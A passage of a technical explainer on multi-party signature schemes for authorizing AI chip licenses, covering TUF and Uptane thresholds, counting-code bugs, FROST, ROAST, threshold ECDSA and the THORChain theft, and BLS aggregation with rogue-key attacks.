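The code that counts the signatures removes one item too many from its input, a bug that Andresen traced two days later by stepping through the code with a test. Fixing it would have changed a rule that every computer on the network had to apply identically, and the thread's subject line was a question about whether to schedule a "blockchain split". The bug stayed, and users of these scripts add a dummy value for the code to remove. It was harmless once everyone knew about it, but it shows how hard it is to change a counting rule after thousands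 of machines depend on it.

### The Update Framework and Uptane

The Update Framework is closer to chip licensing, because a device uses it to decide whether to accept a file from outside. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

The Update Framework divides signing among four main roles, each with its own keys and threshold:

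- **Root** signs the list of keys and thresholds for all four roles, which serves as the signer table.
- **Targets** signs the hashes and sizes of the software files.
- **Snapshot** signs a list of the current versions of the targets files.
- **Timestamp** regularly signs a short statement of which snapshot is newest, so that an attacker can't keep presenting an old one.

An automated server holds the timestamp key, because a thief could do little harm with it. The root keys should stay offline. *Technical Options* similarly suggests that AI chips require a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a setting within a fixed range.

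The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* uses "signature threshold" to mean the number of keys that a role needs. This is a count of separate signatures, not a threshold signature like those FROST produces.

Uptane adapts the framework to vehicles, which contain many small computers for functions such as brakes and door locks. It uses two repositories of signed files. People sign the software in the image repository with offline keys, and an automated director repository assigns software to each vehicle. In what Uptane calls full verification, a vehicle's computer checks the signatures from both repositories and confirms that the signed files describe the same software. An attacker who takes over the director can't get new malicious software past this check without also having the image repository's keys. Uptane's deployment guidance gives example thresholds of 5-of-8 for the root keys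 and 3-of-4 for the keys that approve software in the image repository.

Some of a vehicle's processors are too slow or have too little memory for full verification. Uptane lets them do partial verification, which checks only the director's signed list of software. The vehicle's main computer must still perform full verification before it passes anything on. According to Uptane's guidance, the weaker processors have no secure way to learn that a key is no longer valid, and an attacker who has the director's signing key and can send messages on the vehicle's internal network can make them install malicious software. If the director's keys are stolen, the guidance recommends that manufacturers consider updating every vehicle manually, perhaps by asking owners to visit a dealership.

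A modern AI chip should be able to check three signatures easily. This would be harder for the thousands of small circuits described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. If each circuit has room to check only one signature, a larger processor on the chip could count the authorizers' signatures and then send each circuit a single signed approval. An attacker who extracted that processor's key could approve anything on that chip, much as an attacker with the director's key can control a weak processor in a car.

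### Errors in the counting code

Programmers have repeatedly made mistakes in this kind of code. In 2020, the developers of The Update Framework corrected their reference software. According to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, the software had counted every signature from the same key separately. Anyone with one valid key could meet the threshold by signing several times, as in the second run in the table of examples.

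Amazon's tough, a software library for the framework, had the same flaw, and RustSec, a database of security problems in Rust software, lists version 0.7.1 as the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6966* (2026) reported in April that an attacker could still duplicate a valid signature to meet the threshold for roles that act on another role's behalf. The earlier fix apparently missed this part of the code, since AWS's *Issues in tough library and tuftool CLI utility* (2026) lists all versions from 0.1.0 to 0.21 as affected by that month's group of flaws.

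GitLab's *GHSA-3633-5h82-39pq* (2022) describes how another version of the framework, go-tuf, mishandled a public key that appeared under several IDs. An attacker who could insert keys could make devices accept a change with too few signatures, according to Go (2022), the programming language's official vulnerability report. The pseudocode in *Technical Options* could fail similarly, because it skips repeated names without checking for repeated keys. If the signer table listed A's key under both "A" and "F", A would have two votes. The Update Framework calculates each key's ID from a hash of the key, and a chip could do the same or reject any table that repeats a key. But code can't detect an organization that secretly controls two different keys.

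OSV's *GHSA-fphv-w9fq-2525* (January 2026) reported that go-tuf accepted a threshold of zero, which turned off signature checking. The pseudocode doesn't check its threshold either, so a chip should reject any signer table in which *m* is less than 1 or greater than *n*.

Testing can catch such errors. The docs.rs page *tuf 0.3.0-beta4*, which documents a Rust version of TUF, includes tests that one signature fails to meet a threshold of two and that a signature from an unauthorized key doesn't count. A chip maker would also need tests for duplicate signatures, duplicate keys and impossible thresholds.

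An error that reached customers would be harder to fix on AI chips than in ordinary software, because an owner who benefits from it has no reason to install the correction. Requiring a minimum firmware version in each license would normally force the update. But if the error lets one key count three times, an owner with one stolen key can forge licenses that don't require the new firmware.

Extra signatures also add little protection against physical attacks on the check. *Technical Options* describes voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power supply as it checks a signature, so that an invalid signature passes. An attacker could bypass all three signatures with a single glitch during the final step, when the chip compares the number of valid signatures with *m*. Chips can guard against this by repeating important steps and comparing the results. Petrie's single-signature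 check is also vulnerable to glitching, but it has no counting code that could contain errors.

### What the list reveals

Anyone who handles a license can see which authorizers signed it, and anyone who can read the firmware can find the full list of authorizers and the threshold. This helps establish who was responsible for a license, but it also shows a smuggler how many keys to steal and whose. A smuggler who compares licenses over several months might notice that A, C and E do nearly all the signing, and then concentrate on bribing their staff.

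This exposure does little harm to regulators with a public legal role, since their names are known anyway. It matters more for an authorizer that might face retaliation, such as the agency of a small state that refuses licenses to a powerful neighbor. But a missing signature is weak evidence of a refusal, because the chip needs only three signatures and B may not have been asked to sign.

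## Joint Schnorr signatures with FROST

Three authorizers can produce a single signature without rebuilding a key if signing splits into calculations that each can do alone. Schnorr signatures have this property, and Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg used it in 2020 to design FROST, a protocol that lets any *m* of *n* share holders sign together. The usual reference is RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024).

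### Schnorr signatures

A Schnorr scheme starts from a public number *g*, the generator, whose powers repeat after a very large prime number of steps. The private key is a number *s*, and the public key is *PK* = *g*^*s*. Cryptographers call the task of working out *s* from *PK* the discrete logarithm problem. To sign a message *M*, the key holder takes three steps:

1. Pick a fresh secret random number *r*, the signing nonce, and calculate *R* = *g*^*r*.
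2. Calculate *c* = *H*(*R*, *PK*, *M*), a hash of *R*, the public key and the message. Cryptographers call *c* the challenge, but it has nothing to do with the chip challenges that some licenses contain.
3. Calculate *z* = *r* + *c* · *s*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*).

To check a signature, a chip recalculates *c* and tests whether *g*^*z* = *R* · *PK*^*c*. A genuine signature passes because *g*^(*r* + *cs*) = *g*^*r* · (*g*^*s*)^*c*. The signature doesn't reveal the key because *z* is the sum of two numbers, *r* and *cs*, that only the signer knows.

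This example uses the earlier key, 7, with 64 as the generator and arithmetic modulo 103, where the powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps. The public key is 64⁷ = 34. With a nonce of 11, *R* is 64¹¹ = 14. If the hash gives *c* = 5, then *z* = 11 + 5 × 7 = 46, which is 12 modulo 17. The chip calculates 64¹² and 14 × 34⁵ and gets 72 both times.

### The same signature from three shares

Now nobody has the key. A, B and C hold the shares 15, 16 and 10, and the weights that would rebuild the key from them are 3, −3 and 1. Each picks its own nonce, here 2, 5 and 4, and publishes 64 to the power of that nonce. Multiplying the three published numbers adds their exponents, so the product is 64 to the power of 11, which gives *R* = 14. Once they know *c* = 5, each authorizer computes its partial signature by adding its nonce to *c* times its weighted share.

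| Authorizer | Share | Weight | Nonce | Published number | Partial signature (mod 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 2 | 79 | 2 + 5 × 3 × 15 = 227, or 6 |
| B | 16 | −3 | 5 | 93 | 5 − 5 × 3 × 16 = −235, or 3 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 4 | 61 | 4 + 5 × 1 × 10 = 54, or 3 |

The partial signatures add up to 12, so the license carries the signature (14, 12). A single key holder with the nonce 11 would have produced this signature too, and it passes the same check. The signature does not show which three authorizers signed.

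A nonce hides each share just as it hides a whole key. Someone who records every message between A, B and C gets one license but not the key, so they need a quorum to sign again for the next license. By contrast, once a quorum has reconstructed a key, whoever holds the key can sign more licenses without the quorum's approval.

This toy version leaves out one ingredient, the binding factor, and without it an attacker could forge licenses.

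### Creating a key that nobody has held

Connolly and colleagues assume that the authorizers already have their shares. Their main specification covers only signing, and an appendix describes how a trusted dealer can create the shares. Komlo and Goldberg's original paper also contains a distributed key generation protocol that needs no dealer. For a 3-of-5 rule it works like this:

1. Each of the five authorizers picks its own random parabola.
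2. Each publishes the numbers that define its parabola, disguised as powers of *g* as in Feldman's method. It adds a proof, in effect a small Schnorr signature, that it knows its parabola's height at zero.
3. Each privately sends every other authorizer the height of its parabola at that authorizer's position.
4. Each recipient checks the heights against the published numbers and stops the process if one is wrong.
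5. Each adds up the five heights for its own position, including the one from its own parabola. The total is its share.

The sum of five parabolas is another parabola, and its height at zero is the private key. If the five heights at zero were 4, 9, 1, 12 and 15, the key would be 41 modulo 17, which is 7. Two corrupt authorizers would know only their own two numbers. Anyone can calculate the public key by multiplying the five disguised values for height zero. The proof in the second step stops an authorizer from waiting for the others and then publishing a value that cancels their contributions.

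All five authorizers must see the same published numbers. Otherwise they could end up with incompatible shares, and a chip maker might build in a public key that no quorum can sign for. Having different trios sign a few test licenses before production starts would catch this. Blockstream's *The Key to FROST* presents ChillDKG, a draft specification for this stage, as a step towards production use in Bitcoin, where FROST had so far appeared only in experimental software.

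### Signing a license step by step

A coordinator passes messages between the signers. It could be one of the authorizers, the chip owner or a separate office. In the full protocol each signer *i* has two nonces instead of one:

1. Signer *i* picks secret nonces *dᵢ* and *eᵢ*, and sends the coordinator the commitments *Dᵢ* = *g*^*dᵢ* and *Eᵢ* = *g*^*eᵢ*. A commitment fixes a nonce without revealing it.
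2. The coordinator sends every signer the license *M* and a list *L* of all the signers' commitments.
3. Each signer reads the license, confirms that its own commitments are on the list, and calculates a binding factor for every signer: *ρᵢ* = *H*(*PK*, *M*, *L*, *i*).
4. Each signer multiplies the terms *Dᵢ* · *Eᵢ*^*ρᵢ* of all the signers to get *R*, and then calculates *c* = *H*(*R*, *PK*, *M*).
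5. Signer *i* sends back its partial signature, *zᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *ρᵢeᵢ* + *cλᵢsᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is its share and *λᵢ* its weight. It then deletes both nonces.
6. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get *z*, checks (*R*, *z*) with the ordinary public key, and issues the license.

The first step doesn't involve the license, so signers can send commitments ahead of time and later send only one message per license. But they have to guard the stored nonces as closely as their shares. A thief who had A's two nonces and saw the matching partial signature could solve the equation in the fifth step for A's share.

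The coordinator handles no secrets, and the signers can communicate over public channels as long as they can tell who sent each message. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a corrupt coordinator working with two corrupt authorizers can't forge a license, but the coordinator can block every license by refusing to pass on messages. The signers can avoid depending on the coordinator by sending their commitments and partial signatures directly to one another.

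The protection also depends on each authorizer checking the message before signing it in the third step. Connolly and colleagues recommend this check because an attacker doesn't need to compromise a signer that approves anything it receives. FROST takes the whole message as input, not just a hash, so an authorizer's software can compare the device ID and allowance with its own records.

### Why one nonce is not enough

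Without the binding factor, an attacker could combine an honest signer's partial signatures on several licenses into a partial signature on a license that the signer never saw. Suppose the attacker controls signers A and B, while C is honest and agrees to license chips 1 and 2 but not chip 3.

In the toy run, C's partial signature for chip 1 was 3, with the nonce 4 and *c* = 5. If C is signing for chip 2 at the same time, with the nonce 9 and *c* = 6, its partial signature is 9 + 6 × 10 = 69, or 1 modulo 17. The two partial signatures add up to 4. C would also have sent 4 for a license with the nonce 13 and *c* = 11, because 13 + 11 × 10 = 123, which is 4 modulo 17. If chip 3's license has *c* = 11, the attacker now has C's partial signature for it.

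With full-size numbers, such a match would never happen by luck, but A and B can search for one if they wait to see C's commitments in every open session before choosing their own. Each choice they try gives a new value of *c* for that session, and they look for a combination of values that adds up to the *c* of the forged license. A few hundred simultaneous sessions make the search easy, and an authority that renews a million licenses could well have that many open.

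The search works only if C's nonces stay fixed while A and B try different commitments. The binding factor prevents this because it depends on the license and on everyone's commitments. Whenever A changes its commitment, C's combined nonce, *d* + *ρe*, also changes, and the earlier part of the search becomes useless. Requiring signers to finish one license before starting the next would also stop the attack, but it would make signing far slower.

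### What a repeated nonce gives away

Suppose C reuses the nonce 4 in the toy version, for a license with *c* = 8. Its partial signature is 4 + 8 × 10 = 84, or 16 modulo 17. Subtracting the earlier partial signature, 3, removes the nonce and leaves 13, which is C's share multiplied by the difference between the two values of *c*. That difference is also 3, and dividing 13 by 3 modulo 17 gives C's share, 10. The post *Dangers Of Determinism In Threshold Signatures* derives the same equation for an ordinary Schnorr key. In FROST, an attacker would generally need three partial signatures made with the same pair of nonces, because there are two unknown nonces to eliminate.

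This can happen without an attack on the signer's machine. An administrator who restores the machine from a backup may also restore nonces that it has already used.

Ordinary Ed25519, a widely used form of Schnorr signature, avoids random nonces by calculating each nonce from the private key and the message. This is safe for a single signer because signing the same message twice produces the same signature. It would be dangerous in joint signing because a corrupt authorizer could ask to repeat a failed session for the same license and change its own commitments, which would change *c* while C's nonces stayed the same. Connolly and colleagues therefore require fresh randomness for every nonce. They mix 32 new random bytes with the signer's share, which also gives some protection if the random number generator is poor. The chance that a signer repeats a nonce is then at most one in 2¹²⁸, even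 after 2⁶⁴ signatures.

If someone tampers with C's machine so that it uses predictable nonces, only C's share leaks, and the thief still needs two more.

### What the security proofs cover

*Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures*, by Bellare, Crites and colleagues, sets out the security definitions on which RFC 9591 relies. Its main result is that an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to *m* − 1 signers cannot produce a valid signature on a message that no honest signer agreed to sign. The proof assumes that the shares were created and distributed securely, that the hash function behaves like a random function, and that a problem slightly easier than the discrete logarithm is still hard. In that problem, roughly, someone who can have ten exponents revealed on request must find an eleventh. A large quantum computer would break the last assumption.

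This result covers static attackers, who choose which authorizers to corrupt before the protocol starts. An intelligence agency would watch first and then pick its targets. This is an adaptive attack, and whether FROST withstands it was an open question for years.

Crites, Katz and colleagues (2025) partly answered this in *On the Adaptive Security of FROST*. Under the same assumptions as before, they proved that FROST is secure against an adaptive attacker who corrupts at most (*m* − 1)/2 signers, which is one authorizer under a 3-of-5 rule. Their proof for up to *m* − 1 signers also assumes that a new search problem is hard. In *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, Crites and Stewart (2025) showed that this kind of extra assumption is unavoidable for FROST and many similar schemes unless the schemes are changed. They described an attack that would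 work if a certain search problem turned out to be easy. It applies to schemes that publish *g*^*sᵢ* for each share, which FROST does so that a coordinator can check partial signatures.

Nobody has carried out the attack, because nobody knows how to solve the search problem efficiently. According to Crites's slides for a January 2026 workshop at NIST, this problem is equivalent to a well-studied problem in coding theory. Many related problems are known to be hard, but those results do not quite cover the sizes that Schnorr signatures use.

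The gap matters much less for a small group of regulators. With five authorizers, an attacker could control only ten possible pairs. In a security proof, guessing the pair in advance succeeds one time in ten, so the static result also covers adaptive attackers, with a guarantee at most ten times weaker. That loss is negligible in cryptography. A 67-of-100 rule has more than 10²⁶ possible groups, so the same argument gives almost no useful guarantee.

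Larger groups may soon have alternatives. *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-round variant that is secure against adaptive attackers without the new assumption. *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (Eurocrypt, May 2026) describes a protocol that relies only on the discrete logarithm problem but adds a third round. Both protocols also produce Schnorr signatures, so authorizers could in principle switch to either later without changing the check on the chip.

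### Stalled signers and ROAST

Replacing a missing FROST signer means starting over, which isn't necessary with a signature list. Suppose A, B and C send commitments, then C stops responding and D takes its place. *R* changes because D's commitments replace C's. The weights also change, with A's going from 3 to 14 modulo 17. The partial signatures that A and B have already sent were computed with the old *R* and weights, so both must sign again with new nonces.

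A wrong partial signature also makes the final signature invalid, but the coordinator can find out who sent it. In the toy run, C's partial signature should satisfy 64³ = 61 × 100⁵, where 61 is C's commitment and 100 is the public counterpart of its share. Both sides are 9 modulo 103. If C had sent 4 instead of 3, the left side would have been 61. To save work, the coordinator can test the final signature first and check the partial signatures only if that test fails.

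These checks can't identify a signer who doesn't answer. The coordinator could set a deadline, but it couldn't tell a slow authorizer from an obstructive one, and an attacker who can delay network traffic could make honest authorizers miss the deadline.

ROAST, a procedure that runs on top of FROST, works without deadlines. Ruffing, Jin and Nick, in *ROAST*, describe a coordinator that keeps a list of available signers. Whenever the list contains at least *m* names, the coordinator removes *m* of them and starts a session with those signers. A signer returns to the list only after sending a correct partial signature. Under the 3-of-5 rule, with C and E obstructing, a run could go like this:

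1. The coordinator starts a session with A, B and C. A and B respond and return to the list, but C stalls.
2. It starts another with A, B and E. Again A and B respond, and E stalls.
3. It starts a third with A, B and D, and all three respond. The license is ready.

Each obstructive signer can hold up only one session at a time. If at least *m* signers cooperate, at most *n* − *m* are obstructive, so the coordinator needs at most *n* − *m* + 1 sessions. Here that is three, compared with ten if it started one for every possible trio. If C later answers, the first session produces a second signature on the same license. This is harmless because a chip that has used the license rejects its ID the second time.

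Ruffing and colleagues tested ROAST with a coordinator and signers on different continents, under a rule that any 67 of 100 signers could produce a signature. Even when 33 signers tried to disrupt the process, the other 67 produced a signature within a few seconds. The signers were automated, so the test shows that the protocol adds little delay but doesn't show how quickly five governments could agree. ROAST can't produce a license if three of five authorizers refuse, and it relies on the coordinator to keep starting sessions. If three authorizers each ran a coordinator, at least one coordinator would be honest as long as no more than two of the five authorizers were corrupt.

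### Which chips can check a FROST signature

RFC 9591 specifies FROST for five combinations of mathematical group and hash function. Two of them produce ordinary Ed25519 and Ed448 signatures, which any chip that follows the published standard for those schemes can verify without special support for FROST.

The names of the other combinations can be misleading. One uses P-256, an elliptic curve familiar from ECDSA, the other widely used family of signatures based on discrete logarithms. But FROST on P-256 still produces Schnorr signatures, so a circuit built to check ECDSA on that curve would reject them. Two kinds of Schnorr signature may also be incompatible. *BIP445* (siv2r, 2026) proposed a separate FROST specification for Bitcoin because Bitcoin writes its public keys in a shorter form that RFC 9591 doesn't support.

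One variant of the protocol saves computation for the signers but no longer guarantees that the signers who start a session are the ones who produce the signature. Connolly and colleagues advise against it for that reason. License authorizers have an additional reason to avoid it, because they may later have to explain who approved what.

If a chip checks licenses in firmware, its maker can add Ed25519 in an update. A chip with a license check fixed in its circuits or permanent memory accepts only the algorithm its designers chose. If they chose ECDSA, the authorizers need a threshold version of ECDSA.

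### Threshold ECDSA

An ECDSA signature contains the number *z* = (*h* + *r* · *s*) / *k*, where *h* is the hash of the message, *s* is the private key, *k* is the signing nonce, and *r* is a public number calculated from *g*^*k*. A Schnorr signer only adds the nonce to a multiple of the key, so each authorizer can do its part separately. ECDSA divides the key by the nonce, and both are secret. If A and B each hold part of the nonce and part of the key, the calculation includes products such as A's part of the nonce times B's part of the key, which neither can calculate alone.

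Threshold ECDSA protocols turn each of these products into a sum. If A has 3 and B has 5, the protocol might leave A with 11 and B with 4, which add up to the product, 15. Neither learns the other's number. Many protocols do this with Paillier encryption, which lets B multiply A's encrypted number by its own without decrypting it. Every pair of signers must do this for every signature. The signers must also prove to each other that their encryption keys have the right form and that their hidden numbers are within the allowed range, since a dishonest signer could otherwise use malformed values to extract parts of the others' shares.

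Programmers have often implemented these proofs incorrectly or left them out. The security company Verichains examined several popular implementations in late 2022 and found that attackers could extract the key from most of them, although many had passed multiple security audits.

In May 2026, a flaw of this kind led to a theft from THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. THORChain keeps customers' money in vaults controlled by groups of operators who sign jointly, and it used GG20, a threshold ECDSA protocol from 2020. According to THORChain, a new operator joined one of the five groups on May 13, obtained that vault's whole private key within two days, and took about $10.7 million. In July, THORChain attributed the theft to a combination of three minor flaws in the signing software. The software's original developers had fixed all three by 2024, but the network was running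 an older version. Vaults on blockchains that use EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, were not vulnerable.

One dishonest participant had gotten around a rule meant to require many. THORChain's software detected the missing money within minutes by comparing its records with public blockchains, but a forged chip license would leave no such public trace.

The attacker deliberately caused 864 signing attempts to fail. This was a warning sign, but nobody was tracking failures by operator. Licensing authorities could count failed sessions for each signer and suspend anyone with an unusual number. They would also choose their members, whereas THORChain admits anyone who puts up enough money. But an attacker can still take over an appointed regulator's machine.

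THORChain plans to move to Schnorr-based signing or to DKLS, a threshold ECDSA protocol that avoids Paillier encryption. Before the theft, it already intended to replace GG20, but in 2025 it was still waiting for a version of DKLS that could identify disruptive signers. FROST's equations are much simpler, which leaves fewer opportunities for this type of mistake, although a programmer can still mishandle nonces. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* introduced a public catalogue, compiled by developers and auditors, of recurring implementation mistakes in joint computation, and cited the THORChain theft as its first example.

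### Standards and deployments

FROST is used in practice, according to *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025), though mostly around cryptocurrencies. A glossary by the payments company Spark notes that the Zcash Foundation, which supports a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, maintains an implementation in the programming language Rust. Least Authority's *Ensuring the Secure Use of the FROST Protocol* reports on an audit of a Zcash demonstration with a FROST server and a client program.

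Government regulators may want more official backing than RFC 9591 provides, since it represents the consensus of a research group and is explicitly not an internet standard. In January 2026, NIST issued a formal call for such schemes, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). Designers must present a preview before submitting a full package, and NIST held the third round of previews, with 24 talks, between September 30 and October 13, 2026. A chip maker that builds in a standard Ed25519 check doesn't have to wait for the outcome, because the authorizers can choose or replace the joint signing protocol later.

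## Joint and aggregated BLS signatures

BLS signatures have no nonce, so authorizers can sign at different times without contacting each other, and anyone can combine the results. FROST signers need two rounds because they have to jointly build the nonce that every Schnorr signature contains. Boneh, Lynn and Shacham wanted signatures short enough for people to type, such as a software registration code on a CD label (*Short signatures from the Weil pairing*, 2001). Their sample signature is 26 characters long.

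### What a pairing does

A BLS private key is a number *s*, and the public key is *PK* = *g*^*s*, as in a Schnorr scheme. The signer hashes the license *M* to *H*(*M*), which is a power of *g* instead of an ordinary string of bits. The signature is σ = *H*(*M*)^*s*.

To check it, a chip must confirm that the exponent that turns *g* into *PK* also turns *H*(*M*) into σ, without knowing that exponent. It does this with a pairing, a function *e* that takes two inputs and has this property:

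*e*(*u*^*a*, *v*^*b*) = *e*(*u*, *v*)^(*ab*)

An exponent can therefore move from one input to the other. The chip tests whether *e*(σ, *g*) = *e*(*H*(*M*), *PK*). For a genuine signature, both sides equal *e*(*H*(*M*), *g*)^*s*.

The earlier example used the private key 7, the generator 64 and the public key 34, modulo 103. If a license hashes to 9, its signature is 9⁷ = 61. The generator, public key, hash and signature are all powers of 8, so a simple pairing can multiply the exponents of its two inputs and return 8 to that power. Pairing the signature, 8⁸, with the generator, 8², gives 8¹⁶. Pairing the hash, 8⁶, with the public key, 8¹⁴, gives 8⁸⁴. The powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps, so 8⁸⁴ equals 8¹⁶ and the signature passes.

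Finding the exponents is easy here only because the numbers are small. Real pairings use special elliptic curves that let a computer calculate the pairing without finding any exponents. Each check takes two pairings, which makes it slower than a Schnorr check.

The hash function must not reveal which power of *g* it has produced. In the example, 9 is 64³, and anyone who knows the exponent 3 can forge the signature from the public key alone, because 34³ is also 61. With a suitable hash function, forging a signature is as hard as calculating *g*^(*ab*) from *g*, *g*^*a* and *g*^*b*. Today's computers can't do this calculation with large numbers, but a large quantum computer could.

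### Threshold BLS needs no conversation

*Threshold Signatures, Multisignatures and Blind Signatures* (Boldyreva, 2003) splits BLS signing among several share holders. The authorizers first run distributed key generation, which requires them to exchange messages. After that, authorizer *i* approves a license by sending one partial signature, σ*ᵢ* = *H*(*M*)^*sᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is its share. Whoever collects *m* of these raises each to its signer's weight and multiplies the results. The weights are those that would rebuild the key from the shares.

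The table shows two different quorums approving the license that hashes to 9.

| Authorizer | Share | Partial signature | Weight with A, B and C | Weight with A, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 9¹⁵ = 14 | 3 | 14 |
| B | 16 | 9¹⁶ = 23 | −3 | −2 |
| C | 10 | 9¹⁰ = 76 | 1 | |
| D | 14 | 9¹⁴ = 13 | | 6 |

For the first quorum, 14³ × 23⁻³ × 76 is 61 modulo 103. For the second, 14¹⁴ × 23⁻² × 13⁶ is also 61 modulo 103, which is the signature the whole key would produce. The chip needs only one public key and one signature, and it cannot determine which authorizers signed.

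A BLS signer needs only the license and its own share to produce a partial signature, whereas a FROST signer's part also depends on who else is signing. Whoever combines the BLS partial signatures applies the weights then. If C stops responding, the owner can ask D instead, and A and B don't have to sign again. There are no sessions for an obstructive signer to stall, so the authorizers don't need ROAST. The combiner can also identify a false partial signature by testing whether *e*(σ*ᵢ*, *g*) = *e*(*H*(*M*), *g*^*sᵢ*).

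To renew a million chips, each authorizer could sign its own batch and publish a million partial signatures. FROST signers who prepared nonces in advance could do much the same, but they would have to guard a million pairs of nonces. A BLS signer needs to protect only its key share. Restoring its machine from a backup can't cause a nonce to repeat, and a poor random number generator can't weaken signatures once the key exists.

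Each license also has only one valid signature under a given public key, so a tampered signing machine cannot hide information about its share in its choice of signature. This prevents the leak described earlier, in which a machine reveals its key through predictable nonces, but the machine could still leak its share in other ways.

The disadvantage is that a partial signature stays usable. Suppose A and B approve a license, C refuses, and A then changes its mind. A cannot withdraw its partial signature, so the owner can still complete the license by getting one more authorizer to sign, perhaps months later. In FROST, A's partial signature would be useless outside the session in which A made it. BLS licenses therefore need an expiry date or a chip challenge even more than FROST licenses do. Signature lists have the same problem.

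Boldyreva's proof covers attackers who choose in advance which authorizers to corrupt and who corrupt fewer than half of them. This fits a 3-of-5 rule, under which two corrupt authorizers can neither forge a license nor stop the other three from signing. The proof does not cover three corrupt authorizers under a 4-of-6 rule. Her definition of security requires that corrupt signers cannot block a signature, which no scheme could guarantee in this case because the three honest authorizers would be one short of a quorum.

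### Separate keys, one combined signature

Boldyreva's paper also describes an aggregated multisignature, which uses the same mathematics without splitting a key. Each authorizer creates its own key pair and signs the license with an ordinary BLS signature. Anyone can then multiply the signatures into one (or add them, in the usual notation for elliptic curves). The license also carries a bitmap, with one bit for each authorizer, that shows who signed. If A, B and D sign, the bitmap is 11010.

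The chip stores all five public keys and checks the license in three steps:

1. It counts the ones in the bitmap and rejects the license if there are fewer than three.
2. It multiplies the public keys of the authorizers that the bitmap names.
3. It checks the combined signature against this combined key, using two pairings, however many authorizers signed.

Suppose A, B and D have these keys and sign the license that hashes to 9:

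| Authorizer | Private key | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 64⁹ = 8 | 9⁹ = 100 |
| B | 2 | 64² = 79 | 9² = 81 |
| D | 5 | 64⁵ = 93 | 9⁵ = 30 |
| Combined | (nobody calculates this) | 66 | 23 |

The private keys add up to 16. Since 64¹⁶ = 66 and 9¹⁶ = 23, the license passes. If the owner changes the bitmap to 11001 to name E instead of D, the chip multiplies a different set of keys and the signature fails.

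The bitmap also prevents the double-counting errors that have affected signature lists, since A has only one position in it. If the license instead used a list of names and A appeared three times, the chip would calculate *PK*_A³, and A could pass the check alone by submitting its own signature cubed. The chip must still reject a signer table with duplicate keys.

Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *BLS Signatures*, a draft specification, give sizes for the curve that most BLS software uses. Public keys take 48 bytes and signatures 96, or the other way round. The draft recommends the shorter public keys for aggregation, because a verifier needs several keys but only one signature. With a million chips to license under the 3-of-5 rule, the two BLS designs compare like this:

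| | Threshold BLS | Aggregated BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizers hold | Five shares of one key | Five separate keys |
| Each license carries | One signature, 48 or 96 bytes | One 96-byte signature and a five-bit bitmap |
| Chip stores | One public key, 96 or 48 bytes | Five public keys, 240 bytes in total, and the threshold |
| License names the signers | No | Yes |

A signature list with three Ed25519 signatures needs 192 bytes plus the signers' names, so aggregation saves only about 100 bytes per license, though the saving grows with the number of signers. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven describe a related scheme in *Compact Multi-signatures for Smaller Blockchains* (2018). The verifier stores a single public key for the whole group and can still identify the signers. For a 50-of-100 rule, they calculate that Bitcoin's signature lists take almost 60 times as much space as their scheme. However,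 all the authorizers must first take part in a joint setup.

### Rogue keys

Multiplying public keys creates a weakness that signature lists don't have. Suppose A has registered the public key *PK*_A = *g*^*a*. E waits to see it, picks a number β, and registers this key:

*PK*_E = *g*^β / *PK*_A

When a chip multiplies the two keys, A's key cancels out:

*PK*_A · *PK*_E = *g*^β

E knows β, so it can calculate *H*(*M*)^β for any license. The chip accepts this as a joint signature by A and E, although A has signed nothing. Under a 3-of-5 rule, E could divide by A's and B's keys and then issue licenses alone, with a bitmap that falsely lists A and B as signers.

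E does not know the private key that matches its registered public key, because that key is β − *a* and only A knows *a*. The chip does not detect this because it never checks a signature by E alone. With a signature list, the chip would check E's signature separately, and E could not produce a valid one.

The usual remedy is a proof of possession: each authorizer must sign its own public key when registering it. But Ristenpart and Yilek, in *The Power of Proofs-of-Possession* (2007), found that the standard form of this proof doesn't stop the attack. E can ask A to sign a message that consists of E's rogue key. A's answer is *H*(*PK*_E)^*a*, and E divides it out:

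*H*(*PK*_E)^β / *H*(*PK*_E)^*a* = *H*(*PK*_E)^(β − *a*)

The result is the proof that E should not be able to produce. Ristenpart and Yilek solved this by using one hash function for proofs and a different one for messages, so that nobody can turn a signature on a message into a proof. With that change, they proved the aggregated scheme secure against rogue keys.

A chip maker can check five proofs once, before it puts the keys in the signer table. If chips accept new tables later, they must either check the new proofs themselves or rely on whoever signs the table. The *BLS Signatures* draft warns that without valid proofs, its fast check for several signatures on one message provides "no security against aggregate signature forgery". The draft also requires software to reject a public key of 1. The matching private key is zero, and any number to the power of zero is 1, so that key's signature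 on every license would be 1 and anyone could produce it.

*BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation* (Boneh, Drijvers and Neven, 2018) describes a scheme that needs no proofs of possession. Whoever combines the signatures first raises each one to a weight, and the verifier raises the matching public key to the same weight. The weights come from a hash of all the signers' public keys, so if E changes its key to cancel A's, the weights change and the keys no longer cancel. This suits cryptocurrencies, where anyone can create a key without registering it. Five known regulators can easily supply proofs of possession, and the chips then avoid the extra exponentiations.

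### MuSig2

MuSig2, by Jonas Nick, Tim Ruffing and Yannick Seurin, is a multisignature scheme for Schnorr keys. Each signer creates its own key, and weights computed by hashing protect the combined key from rogue-key attacks, much as in the BLS version without proofs. Signing takes two rounds, and each signer uses two nonces, as in FROST. The signers produce one ordinary Schnorr signature under the combined key.

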